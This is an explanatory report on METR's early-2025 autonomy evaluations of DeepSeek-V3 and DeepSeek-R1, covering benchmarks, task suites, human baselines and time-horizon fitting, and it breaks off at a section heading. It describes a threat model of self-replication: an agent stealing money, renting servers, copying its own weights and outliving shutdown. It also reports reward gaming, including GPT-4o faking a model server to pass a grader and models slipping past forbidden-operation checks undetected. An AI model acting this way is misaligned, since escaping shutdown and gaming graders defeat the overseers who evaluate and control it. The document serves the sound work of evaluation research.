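# METR's early-2025 autonomy evaluations of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

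## The two DeepSeek models and the organisation that tested them

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model, on 26 December 2024, and R1, a model with extra training in working through hard problems, on 20 January 2025. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters (weights) and run them. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do without human help, tested both on general autonomy tasks (automatically scored work in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning) and on AI research engineering.

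In DeepSeek's own tests, both models had scored close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers. Most of those tests check a model's answers to questions. METR wanted to measure how much work a model can complete on a computer over many steps.

### DeepSeek-V3

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). It has a "mixture of experts" design, in which much of the network consists of small sub-networks, the experts, and a routing step picks the few that best match each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, since all 671 billion parameters must still be held in memory. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) acknowledges that the recommended hardware may be a burden for small teams.

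DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The full training took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

DeepSeek released V3 before R1, but an internal model of the R1 series already existed while the company was finishing V3. DeepSeek used that model's worked solutions in mathematics, programming and logic to produce training examples for V3. The V3 chat model therefore learned some of R1's ways of checking its own work, though DeepSeek deliberately limited the length of its answers.

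### What reinforcement learning added in R1

R1 starts from V3-Base, which is V3 before any training as a chat assistant. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first describes an experiment called R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to this base. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts at a task, a reward rule scores them, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, the rule compared the final answer with the known one, and for programming problems it ran the code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to attempts that kept the reasoning and the answer in separate marked sections, but neither reward scored the reasoning itself.

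For each question the training drew 16 attempts and rated each attempt against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i is its "advantage", which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If four of the sixteen attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If only one of the sixteen is correct, its advantage rises to nearly 3.9, so training pushes more strongly towards correct attempts when they are rare.

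On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew much longer, although training did not reward length, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. But the output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, Guo and colleagues therefore started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. They next trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

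The result is a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Training R1-Zero, creating the training data and training R1 took a further 147,000 chip hours in total. At the same assumed rent, that would cost $294,000, about 5% of the bill for V3.

### DeepSeek's claims against GPT-4o and o1

When DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, it said the gap between open and closed models was narrowing. In the V3 report, it described the model as comparable to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general chat model of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek (2025) made a stronger claim for R1, describing its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", then the best-known reasoning model. A later revision of the R1 paper compares all five models. The scores below are percentages, except for Codeforces, which uses a rating like a chess player's.

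| Benchmark | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (Dec. 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6 | 78.3 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 759 | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
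| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |

On these numbers, the claim of parity with o1 holds in mathematics and competitive programming, is weaker for science questions and code editing, and fails for factual recall. DeepSeek used OpenAI's published scores for o1 because access from mainland China made it difficult to run the model itself, so differences in test conditions may account for small gaps in either direction. Guo and colleagues also admit that their filter for test questions in the training data cannot catch paraphrases, which leaves some doubt about the results on older benchmarks.

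The last row matters most for METR's purposes, because SWE-bench Verified uses real faults from public software projects. The AIME score doubled from V3 to R1, but the SWE-bench Verified score rose by only about seven points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model in R1's sense, scored higher than both DeepSeek models. Guo and colleagues explain that R1 improved less on software tasks because they hardly used them in reinforcement learning, as checking each attempt takes so long. DeepSeek ran the benchmark with a framework called Agentless, which takes a model through a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, proposing repairs and testing them. Because the model never has to choose what to do next, the results do not show how the DeepSeek models act on their own.

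### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

An agent is a model combined with software that lets it act on a computer in several steps, choosing what to do next at each one. For example, a user might want to fix a small program that prints the wrong date every 29 February. A chat model on its own can only suggest a repair and leave the rest to the user. As part of an agent, the same model receives the task and a list of available actions, such as running a command or changing a file. It writes a command to run the program's tests. The software executes the command and returns the error message, which names a file. The model opens that file, finds a line that treats every year as having 365 days, corrects it and runs the tests again. One test still fails because the new line treats 1900 as a leap year. The model revises the line, runs the tests again and submits its work once they all pass.

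The scaffold is the software around the model. It gives the model tools, returns their results and manages the context, which is the text the model can see at each step. In a long task, the record of earlier commands can become too long to fit, and the scaffold then has to drop or shorten something. If it cuts the wrong text, the model can repeat work or lose track of the fault it was repairing.

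If the scaffold accepts commands only in a strict format and the model wraps its commands in ordinary sentences, every step fails and the run scores zero, even though the model could have written the right repair. A tester who notices this can reword the instructions, loosen the format or allow more attempts. Choosing prompts, scaffold and settings so that a test shows what a model can do is called elicitation. Without enough elicitation, a low score may reflect the set-up more than the model.

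A reasoning model may write pages of thought before each command. This can help it foresee the trouble with 1900, but it also takes time and fills the context. Guo and colleagues, who developed R1, report that its structured output is weaker than that of existing models and that it cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators. They also report that it is sensitive to the wording of prompts and does worse when the prompt includes worked examples. A scaffold may still be able to turn R1's text into commands, but these limitations mean that R1 came to agent tests with little training for them.

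### METR and the risks of autonomy

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, grew out of a group called ARC Evals. It now says it studies the most advanced agents to learn whether their developers "are on track to lose control of them". It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. Its list of past partners in risk assessments includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not DeepSeek.

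METR's interest in autonomy goes back to the danger that switching off a misbehaving AI agent might not stop it. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, abilities it called autonomous replication and adaptation. Such an agent might earn or steal money, rent a server, install its own weights there and carry on after its operators had shut down the original. The researchers built four simple agents and gave them 12 relevant tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest. The researchers did not take this as reassurance about the next generation of models, and they warned that once a system can replicate, it becomes harder to establish limits on what else it can do.

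The other danger is that AI agents could speed up AI development. An agent that can do the work of a machine-learning engineer can help build its successor, and if many such agents work at once, capabilities may grow faster than developers or governments can study them. METR lists fully autonomous AI research as the most advanced of the abilities it measures. It chose its later collection of 170 tasks to indicate how far agents could assist in AI research, according to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

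Replication and research both take long chains of actions in which an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A model may answer difficult questions well and still fail at such tasks, for instance because it cannot recover from an unexpected error message. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) give a related reason for METR's approach, which is that benchmark scores were rising quickly but their meaning for real work remained unclear. They therefore expressed ability as the time skilled people need for the same tasks.

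### Testing a model whose weights are public

Users of a closed model such as o1 send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. If a test before release gives a worrying result, the developer can delay the model or add safeguards. After release, the developer can still block users, change the filters or withdraw the model.

These options were no longer available for V3 and R1 by the time METR ran its tests. DeepSeek released V3 under a licence it had written for its earlier models (DeepSeek, 2023), which gives every user a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and distribute the model. The licence forbids military use, among other things, and reserves DeepSeek's right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise", but DeepSeek can do little to enforce that clause on someone else's server. It also cannot easily trace copies, since users need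 neither apply nor register, according to a licence FAQ in DeepSeek's name. R1 came out under the MIT License, which is looser still and places almost no limits on use. In March 2025, DeepSeek released an updated version of V3 under the same licence (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Because DeepSeek-V3's weights are public and its licence expressly permits anyone to evaluate the model, an outside group can test it without depending on the developer's goodwill, and others can repeat the work on the same weights. The results come too late to inform the decision to release the model, but governments, companies and other researchers can use them to learn what models already in circulation can do and how far open models trail closed ones.

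That second task is harder because users can fine-tune an open-weight model, that is, continue its training on examples they choose. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this could undo R1's built-in protections. They rate the safety of the model itself as moderate, about the level of GPT-4o, and higher when combined with a separate risk control system. Someone who runs the weights privately can leave that system out. Fine-tuning can also raise ability. Chan and Miles expected it to produce substantially more competent agents, even when it wasn't aimed at replication. R1 is itself an example of how further training can improve an existing base model for a small share of the original cost, though DeepSeek had expert staff and 512 H800 chips.

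Public weights also remove one obstacle to replication. An agent running on V3 or R1 could download its own weights, while one running on a closed model would first have to steal them. It would still need money, a machine large enough for 671 billion parameters and the ability to set everything up without help. An evaluator can test for that ability, but if the published version fails, a fine-tuned copy or the same weights in a better scaffold might still succeed.

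## The tasks and the earlier models, 2024 to January 2025

When METR began evaluating the DeepSeek models, it already had tasks, timings from skilled people and results for several OpenAI and Anthropic models. It later published the general autonomy tasks as HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). The research engineering tasks form a separate set called RE-Bench.

### The general autonomy tasks

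A task consists of instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, and the files usually contain code, data or documentation. In a task called munge_data, for example, the files include samples of data before and after a change of format. The agent has to work out the conversion rules from the samples and write a Python script that applies them.

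Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 97 HCAST tasks. The shortest take a skilled person about a minute and the longest around 30 hours. Four of their examples give an idea of the range:

| Task | Human time | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| wikipedia_research | 1 minute | Look up simple facts on Wikipedia |
| oxdna_simple | 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
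| munge_data | 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another |
| cuda_backtesting | 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing stock trades so that they run on a graphics chip, aiming for a 30-fold speed-up |

Kwa and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute task is about as hard as the easiest meaningful step in a real software project, such as setting up a common open-source package. A task must take roughly an hour before it could be a paid project of its own.

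The designers wanted tasks that require economically useful skills and that someone with a few years' experience in the field could usually solve, rather than the hardest tasks possible. An agent can complete all of them by typing commands and editing text, and most do not involve images. METR has released 11 of the task families. *Think Fast* (2026), a paper that reuses them, mentions tasks that involve answering questions about a folder of scientific papers, building a basic web server and breaking into a database through a badly protected input field. METR keeps most of the other tasks private to reduce the chance that developers train their models on them.

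The scoring program gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1. Many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For tasks that allow partial scores, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as a failure.

Automatic scoring is consistent, but it can pass work that doesn't accomplish the task. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports this problem in the company's own autonomy tests. In a few attempts across the tests, GPT-4o satisfied the automatic grader without doing the underlying task. For instance, when required to set up an open-source language model on a server so that other programs could send it requests, GPT-4o started a server that accepted the right kind of request but never used a language model to answer.

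METR later found faults in its own collection too. When METR (2026) revised the 170 tasks behind the 2025 paper, it dropped 15 and changed 53, though 13 of those changes affected only the estimate of human time. The tasks usually had confusing instructions, errors in the scoring program or loopholes that let an agent score well without doing the work. METR ran its early-2025 tests before these revisions, which affected about four in ten tasks.

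Many tasks are variations on one idea, so METR groups them into families of one to twenty tasks, according to its March note on methods (METR 2026). One family asks for crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make a 3×3 puzzle is more likely to be able to make a 5×5 one. If every task counted equally, a few large families could dominate the result. Kwa and colleagues therefore give each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*. A family of four then counts twice as much as a family with one task, and a family of sixteen counts four times as much.

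The tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that tend to make work messy, such as changing surroundings, scarce resources and irreversible mistakes. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict, and each extra feature lowered the success rate by roughly 8%.

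### How METR timed people

To compare agents with people, METR needed to know how long each task takes a skilled person, so it hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. These "baseliners" had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and it threw out attempts with problems, such as the use of AI tools it had not allowed.

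The baseliners earned a bonus for completing a task and for doing so faster than others. But under this payment scheme, someone stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by making a quick guess, or by giving up and starting another.

Between 37% and 49% of attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed, depending on which total is used. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes, but they give the number of attempts variously as 454, about 460 and 558.

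METR uses only the successful attempts to calculate how long a task is. It takes their geometric mean:

$$t_{\text{task}} = (t_1 \times t_2 \times \cdots \times t_n)^{1/n}$$

If one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in 120, the task's length is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75. A single very slow attempt therefore has less influence. In the 2025 paper, the lengths of 76 of the 97 HCAST tasks come from baselines. Researchers estimated the other 21 from evidence such as their own trial runs and the lengths of similar tasks.

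Leaving out failed attempts can make a task look shorter than it is. Suppose four people try to find a hidden fault. One happens to look in the right place and finishes in 20 minutes, while the other three give up after two hours. The task's recorded length is then 20 minutes, although most skilled people would need far longer. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be strongest for long tasks, because often fewer than half of the baseliners completed them. An agent that succeeds at such tasks may be more capable than their recorded lengths suggest.

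The researchers also applied the calculation they use for AI agents to the human baseliners. METR paid these people to spend up to eight hours on a task, but their success rate fell to 50% at a task length of about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low because so many people gave up for reasons related to pay. It is therefore a poor guide to when an AI agent has overtaken a skilled person.

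METR's researchers watched 50 of the recordings and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the recorded time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. In a ten-minute task, that could leave as little as two and a half minutes for the work itself.

The task lengths are also based on how long the work takes people who are new to the project. METR measured how much knowing the code matters, using faults in one of its own software repositories. When a program crashed because it could not find a file, a maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and an outside contractor took 81. On the faults that both groups attempted, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. A one-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take a few minutes for an employee who knows the code.

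For the March 2025 paper, METR also added 66 single-step tasks called SWAA (software atomic actions), which take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One, for example, is to pick out the shell script from four files. METR timed its own staff doing the tasks on a web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. With these tasks, METR could measure models as old as GPT-2, for which the HCAST tasks are far too hard.

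### RE-Bench

RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering. Each should take an expert about eight hours, and the aim is to get the best possible score in that time. Several of the scores use "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Task | What the agent must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script for fine-tuning a language model run faster without changing what it does | Logarithm of the running time |
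| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast graphics-chip code that computes running totals | Logarithm of the running time |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model that has its internal representations of words in the wrong order | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best size and training length for a model from much smaller training runs | Loss with the chosen settings plus the error in the predicted loss |
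| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-predicting model from a limited set of operations | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a useful chatbot | Average share of wins against two other versions of the model |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and a scaffold that help GPT-3.5 solve programming problems | Share of 175 problems solved |

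In the fifth task, the agent has to build and train a masked language model (MLM) without using division or exponentiation. An MLM learns to fill in missing words in a passage. Standard language models use both operations to calculate how much each word should influence the others. They exponentiate a list of scores and divide each result by the total, so that the shares add up to one. The agent has to find a substitute for this step, check that the model still learns and then use the remaining time to improve it. In a talk, *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's Beth Barnes explained that such twists make it harder for a model to succeed by repeating a memorised solution.

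The agent's score is log(loss − 1.5), using the natural logarithm. A loss of 2.5 gives a score of 0, a loss of 2.0 gives about −0.69 and a loss of 1.75 gives about −1.39. Each time the agent halves the gap between the loss and 1.5, its score improves by the same amount, so small gains still count when the model is already good. Kwa and colleagues report that models sometimes used forbidden operations indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect, but they found no meaningful effect on their results.

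To combine scores on different scales, such as a logarithm of running time and a share of solved problems, METR compares each score with what human experts achieve on the same task. The experts came from the same pool as the HCAST baseliners, but they had a fixed limit of eight hours and were told to get the highest score they could. METR also tracked their scores at each hour. According to Barnes, the baselines took about 44 expert-days in total.

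To score results as success or failure, Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of experts who worked for seven to nine hours. The experts could use AI tools, which may have raised the threshold. An agent that gets most of the way to the human average still fails, as the models of the time usually did. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, which draws on METR's published records, gives success rates for two later Anthropic models: 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6.

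An agent with eight hours does not have to spend them all on one attempt. In a method called best-of-*k*, a tester runs *k* separate attempts and keeps the one with the best score. The same eight hours could pay for four attempts of two hours each, or sixteen of 30 minutes. Suppose that an agent has a 20% chance of finding a good solution in one hour. If its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is

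$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^8 \approx 0.83$$

Short attempts work well for an agent that makes quick progress and then gets stuck, because each new attempt starts without the earlier mistakes. They are less useful if a good solution needs several hours of continuous work, since no single attempt gets far enough. The tester also needs a reliable way to pick the best result, which the scores in RE-Bench provide.

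Kwa and colleagues note that earlier research had found substantial gains from best-of-*k* on some of these tasks, but their own scaffolds made limited use of extra computation. There was room to spend more, since over 80% of the successful runs in their paper cost less than a tenth of what it would have cost to pay an expert $143.61 an hour for the same task.

### Results for OpenAI and Anthropic models

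In 2024 METR used a simple agent to test GPT-4o on 86 general autonomy tasks from 31 families, and compared the results with those of people given different amounts of time. OpenAI reports that METR found no significant improvement over GPT-4, the company's previous main model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o failed all 100 attempts at tasks related to autonomous replication and all ten attempts at machine-learning engineering tasks that METR had supplied. It could complete individual steps, such as logging in to a remote machine, but often spent a long time on simple mistakes.

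METR then published reports on the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1-preview, an early release of o1. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, METR published a post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For its original o1 evaluation, METR had received a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before the final release.

Kwa and colleagues later measured most of these models on one scale. They ran each model about eight times on each task and calculated its 50% time horizon, the task length at which they expected it to succeed half the time.

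| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 |
| o1 | 39.2 |

METR also ran o1-preview but left it out of the table of horizons. It gave both o1 models different scaffolds from the rest because they seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to feedback.

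The tiny gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o agrees with METR's 2024 finding. It is also much smaller than the uncertainty, since METR's 95% range for GPT-4o is 4.2 to 18.1 minutes. The horizon rose by about 60% in the four months between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which METR tested with the same basic scaffold.

o1's time horizon was only about a third longer than that of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test was about five times as high. Strong results in mathematics were therefore a poor guide to how R1 would do on METR's tasks. Both models also completed some tasks that took people more than four hours, so a time horizon is not an upper limit on the length of task a model can complete.

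To find out what had improved, METR's researchers examined 31 failed runs by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that did not work in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in two. But half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, often by submitting an answer without checking it. The comparison is not entirely fair to o1, because it had solved many of the easier tasks and its failures came from harder ones.

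Individual runs show the same change. While repairing a small Python program, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place and never fixed it. On the same kind of repair, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet first added code in the wrong place and then created duplicates, but it eventually rewrote the whole file and succeeded. Models also got better at reading instructions. Given data on tall buildings and a question about the tallest in the world in 1972, GPT-4o looked only at buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones.

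All the models were still poor at looking for information before they needed it. The instructions for one task pointed to a file that explained how to use an unfamiliar programming interface. Even agents that eventually succeeded usually guessed the commands first and opened the file only after getting an error.

METR also gave GPT-4o, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 the faults from its own repository. The maintainers graded each repair from 0 to 1, as they would a colleague's work. On the crash caused by a missing file, o1 averaged 0.875, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45 and GPT-4o 0.35. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on another fault, where o1 averaged 0.85 and GPT-4o scored 0. On the remaining four, all three models scored 0 or close to it. One of these required only simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts.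 Kwa and colleagues found that the models, unlike many of the human contractors, knew the tools the project used. The models had more trouble keeping track of how a change fitted into the rest of the code.

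## How task results become a time horizon

To calculate a time horizon, METR runs an agent on every task, scores each run as a success or a failure, and fits a curve that relates success to task length. METR introduced this method in its March 2025 paper, and Kwa and colleagues describe it in a revised version that includes models released that April.

### From runs to success rates

METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If an agent completes a task in six of eight runs, its success rate on that task is 75%.

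Scoring each run as 1 or 0 loses no information on tasks that allow only those two scores, but it loses a lot on RE-Bench, where a run counts as a success only if it reaches the experts' average. Suppose that in the Rust programming task, the experts' scaffolds solve 35 of the 175 problems on average. An agent whose scaffold solves 30 problems in all eight runs has a success rate of 0%, the same as an agent that never produces working code. An agent whose scaffold solves 36 problems in four runs and none in the other four has a success rate of 50%.

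Kwa and colleagues report these average success rates for the three groups of tasks:

| Model | SWAA (under a minute) | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 30% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 100% | 38% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 99% | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the original March paper, did best on HCAST but worse than its predecessor on RE-Bench, succeeding in 4% of runs compared with 11%. With seven tasks and eight runs of each, those rates amount to roughly two and six successes out of 56. That is too few to rank the models as research engineers, and the success rates don't measure progress below the threshold.

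As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with partial scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They think using partial scores gets more information from RE-Bench but overstates what recent models can do, because on most tasks averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than reaching human performance in half the runs.

METR then gives each task its family weight, 1/√*n*, and fits the curve.

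### Fitting the curve

The curve gives the probability *p* that an agent completes a task:

$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot \beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task in skilled-human time, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the probability of success is σ(0) = 0.5. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from five minutes to ten has the same effect inside the brackets as doubling it from five hours to ten.

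METR already has *t* from its human baselines. It estimates *h* and β separately for each agent by looking for the pair that makes the agent's actual results most probable. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this means maximising

$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[\,S\log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

where *w* is the weight of the task and *S* is the agent's success rate on it.

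The fit penalizes wrong predictions more heavily the more confident they are. If the curve predicts 99% success and the agent fails every run, the expression in brackets is log 0.01, or about −4.6. With a prediction of 80%, it would be only about −1.6. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model, to remove all failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve could now be steeper.

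Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes a convenient worked example. METR put its 50% time horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed four times in five, at about 15 minutes. These two values are enough to recover the slope. For σ(*x*) to equal 0.8, *x* must be ln 4, or about 1.386, so in natural logarithms

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 59 - \ln 15} \approx \frac{1.386}{1.370} \approx 1.0$$

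When β is 1, the formula simplifies to

$$p = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

For a 30-minute task this gives 59/(59 + 30), or about 66%. For a two-hour task it gives 59/(59 + 120), or about 33%, and for an eight-hour task about 11%. These percentages and the slope are calculated from METR's rounded horizons, and METR did not publish them.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

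When the slope β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and the 20% horizon is four times as long as the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally between a sixth and a quarter of 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.0.

Two numbers, *h* and β, determine the entire curve, so its ends cannot move independently. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at long tasks. The extra successes flatten the curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks.

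A predicted success rate of 33% on two-hour tasks is an average, and an agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where it tracks its measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete.

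Until March 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly subtracted a penalty of β² from the quantity it was maximising, which made every curve slightly too flat. According to METR, this tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the mistake matters little for models from early 2025.

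### SWAA and the first DeepSeek estimates

In exploratory work, METR first estimated the trend using only HCAST and RE-Bench. Across nine models from 2023 and 2024, the time horizon doubled about every six months. But only two of the models dated from 2023, and the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. METR therefore wrote SWAA to extend the trend back to older models.

SWAA has five families of tasks. Three are multiple-choice decisions: which file to open, which team should look into an alert and what to do with a request. The other two ask for a missing word of code and for simple arithmetic. The authors wrote 71 tasks before running any model on them, to avoid favouring tasks that were easy or hard for models. They then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

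The SWAA tasks can't distinguish between models from 2024 and 2025, which all score close to 100%. Even GPT-3.5, which completed 1% of HCAST, scored 95% on SWAA. For newer models, the tasks mainly keep the left end of the curve near the top. This still makes the estimates much more precise, and METR describes the error bars without SWAA as "super wide".

It is unclear whether METR used SWAA in its first estimates for the DeepSeek models. In the log on METR's tracker, the entry for R1 is dated 6 March 2025, before the paper that introduced SWAA, and the entry for V3 is dated 27 June, after it. But METR may have had SWAA results before it published them, and the June entry for V3 doesn't show which tasks METR used in an earlier test. The tracker also doesn't list the tasks used for each first estimate. If METR's first estimate for R1 used only HCAST and RE-Bench, its range of error would probably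 be wider than in the later series. Adding SWAA could also change the estimated horizon even if R1 stayed the same.

### Confidence intervals and close rankings

A different selection of tasks would have given different horizons. METR estimates the size of this effect with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data. It first draws task families at random with replacement, so one family may appear twice and another not at all. It then draws tasks from those families and runs from those tasks in the same way, and fits the curve again. METR repeats this 10,000 times, and the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

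METR draws whole families first because treating 20 similar tasks as 20 independent pieces of evidence would make the interval too narrow.

According to METR, the intervals have usually extended by about a factor of two in each direction. For a horizon of 59 minutes, that would mean a range from half an hour to two hours. The intervals leave out some sources of error, including mistakes in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four.

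Much of the error is common to all the models. If METR happened to choose one-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI agents, it would overestimate every model's horizon, but the order of the models might not change. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, which suggests that the same tasks tend to be easy for different models.

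One model may be reliably ahead of another on these tasks even if their confidence intervals overlap. METR calculates each interval separately, so the published ranges can't show whether this is the case. A better test would draw the same tasks for both models in every round of resampling and count how often each one comes out ahead.

Models share some errors, which makes comparisons between them slightly more precise than the individual estimates. METR says the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller", and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The gap between the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 29 minutes, and o1, at 39, is larger than that but still well within a factor of two. A fourfold gap, such as the one between GPT-4o and o1, is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

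Even a twofold gap can disappear on other tasks. Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real software faults that DeepSeek also used:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18.2 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29.0 | 16.9 |
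| o1 | 39.2 | 51.2 |

On METR's tasks, the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has twice the horizon of GPT-4o, but on SWE-bench Verified the two models have equal horizons. The absolute values also differ between the two task sets, partly because SWE-bench Verified uses estimates of how long a task would take an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. When METR's contractors attempted four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" group, they took 33 minutes on average.

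### METR's earlier unit

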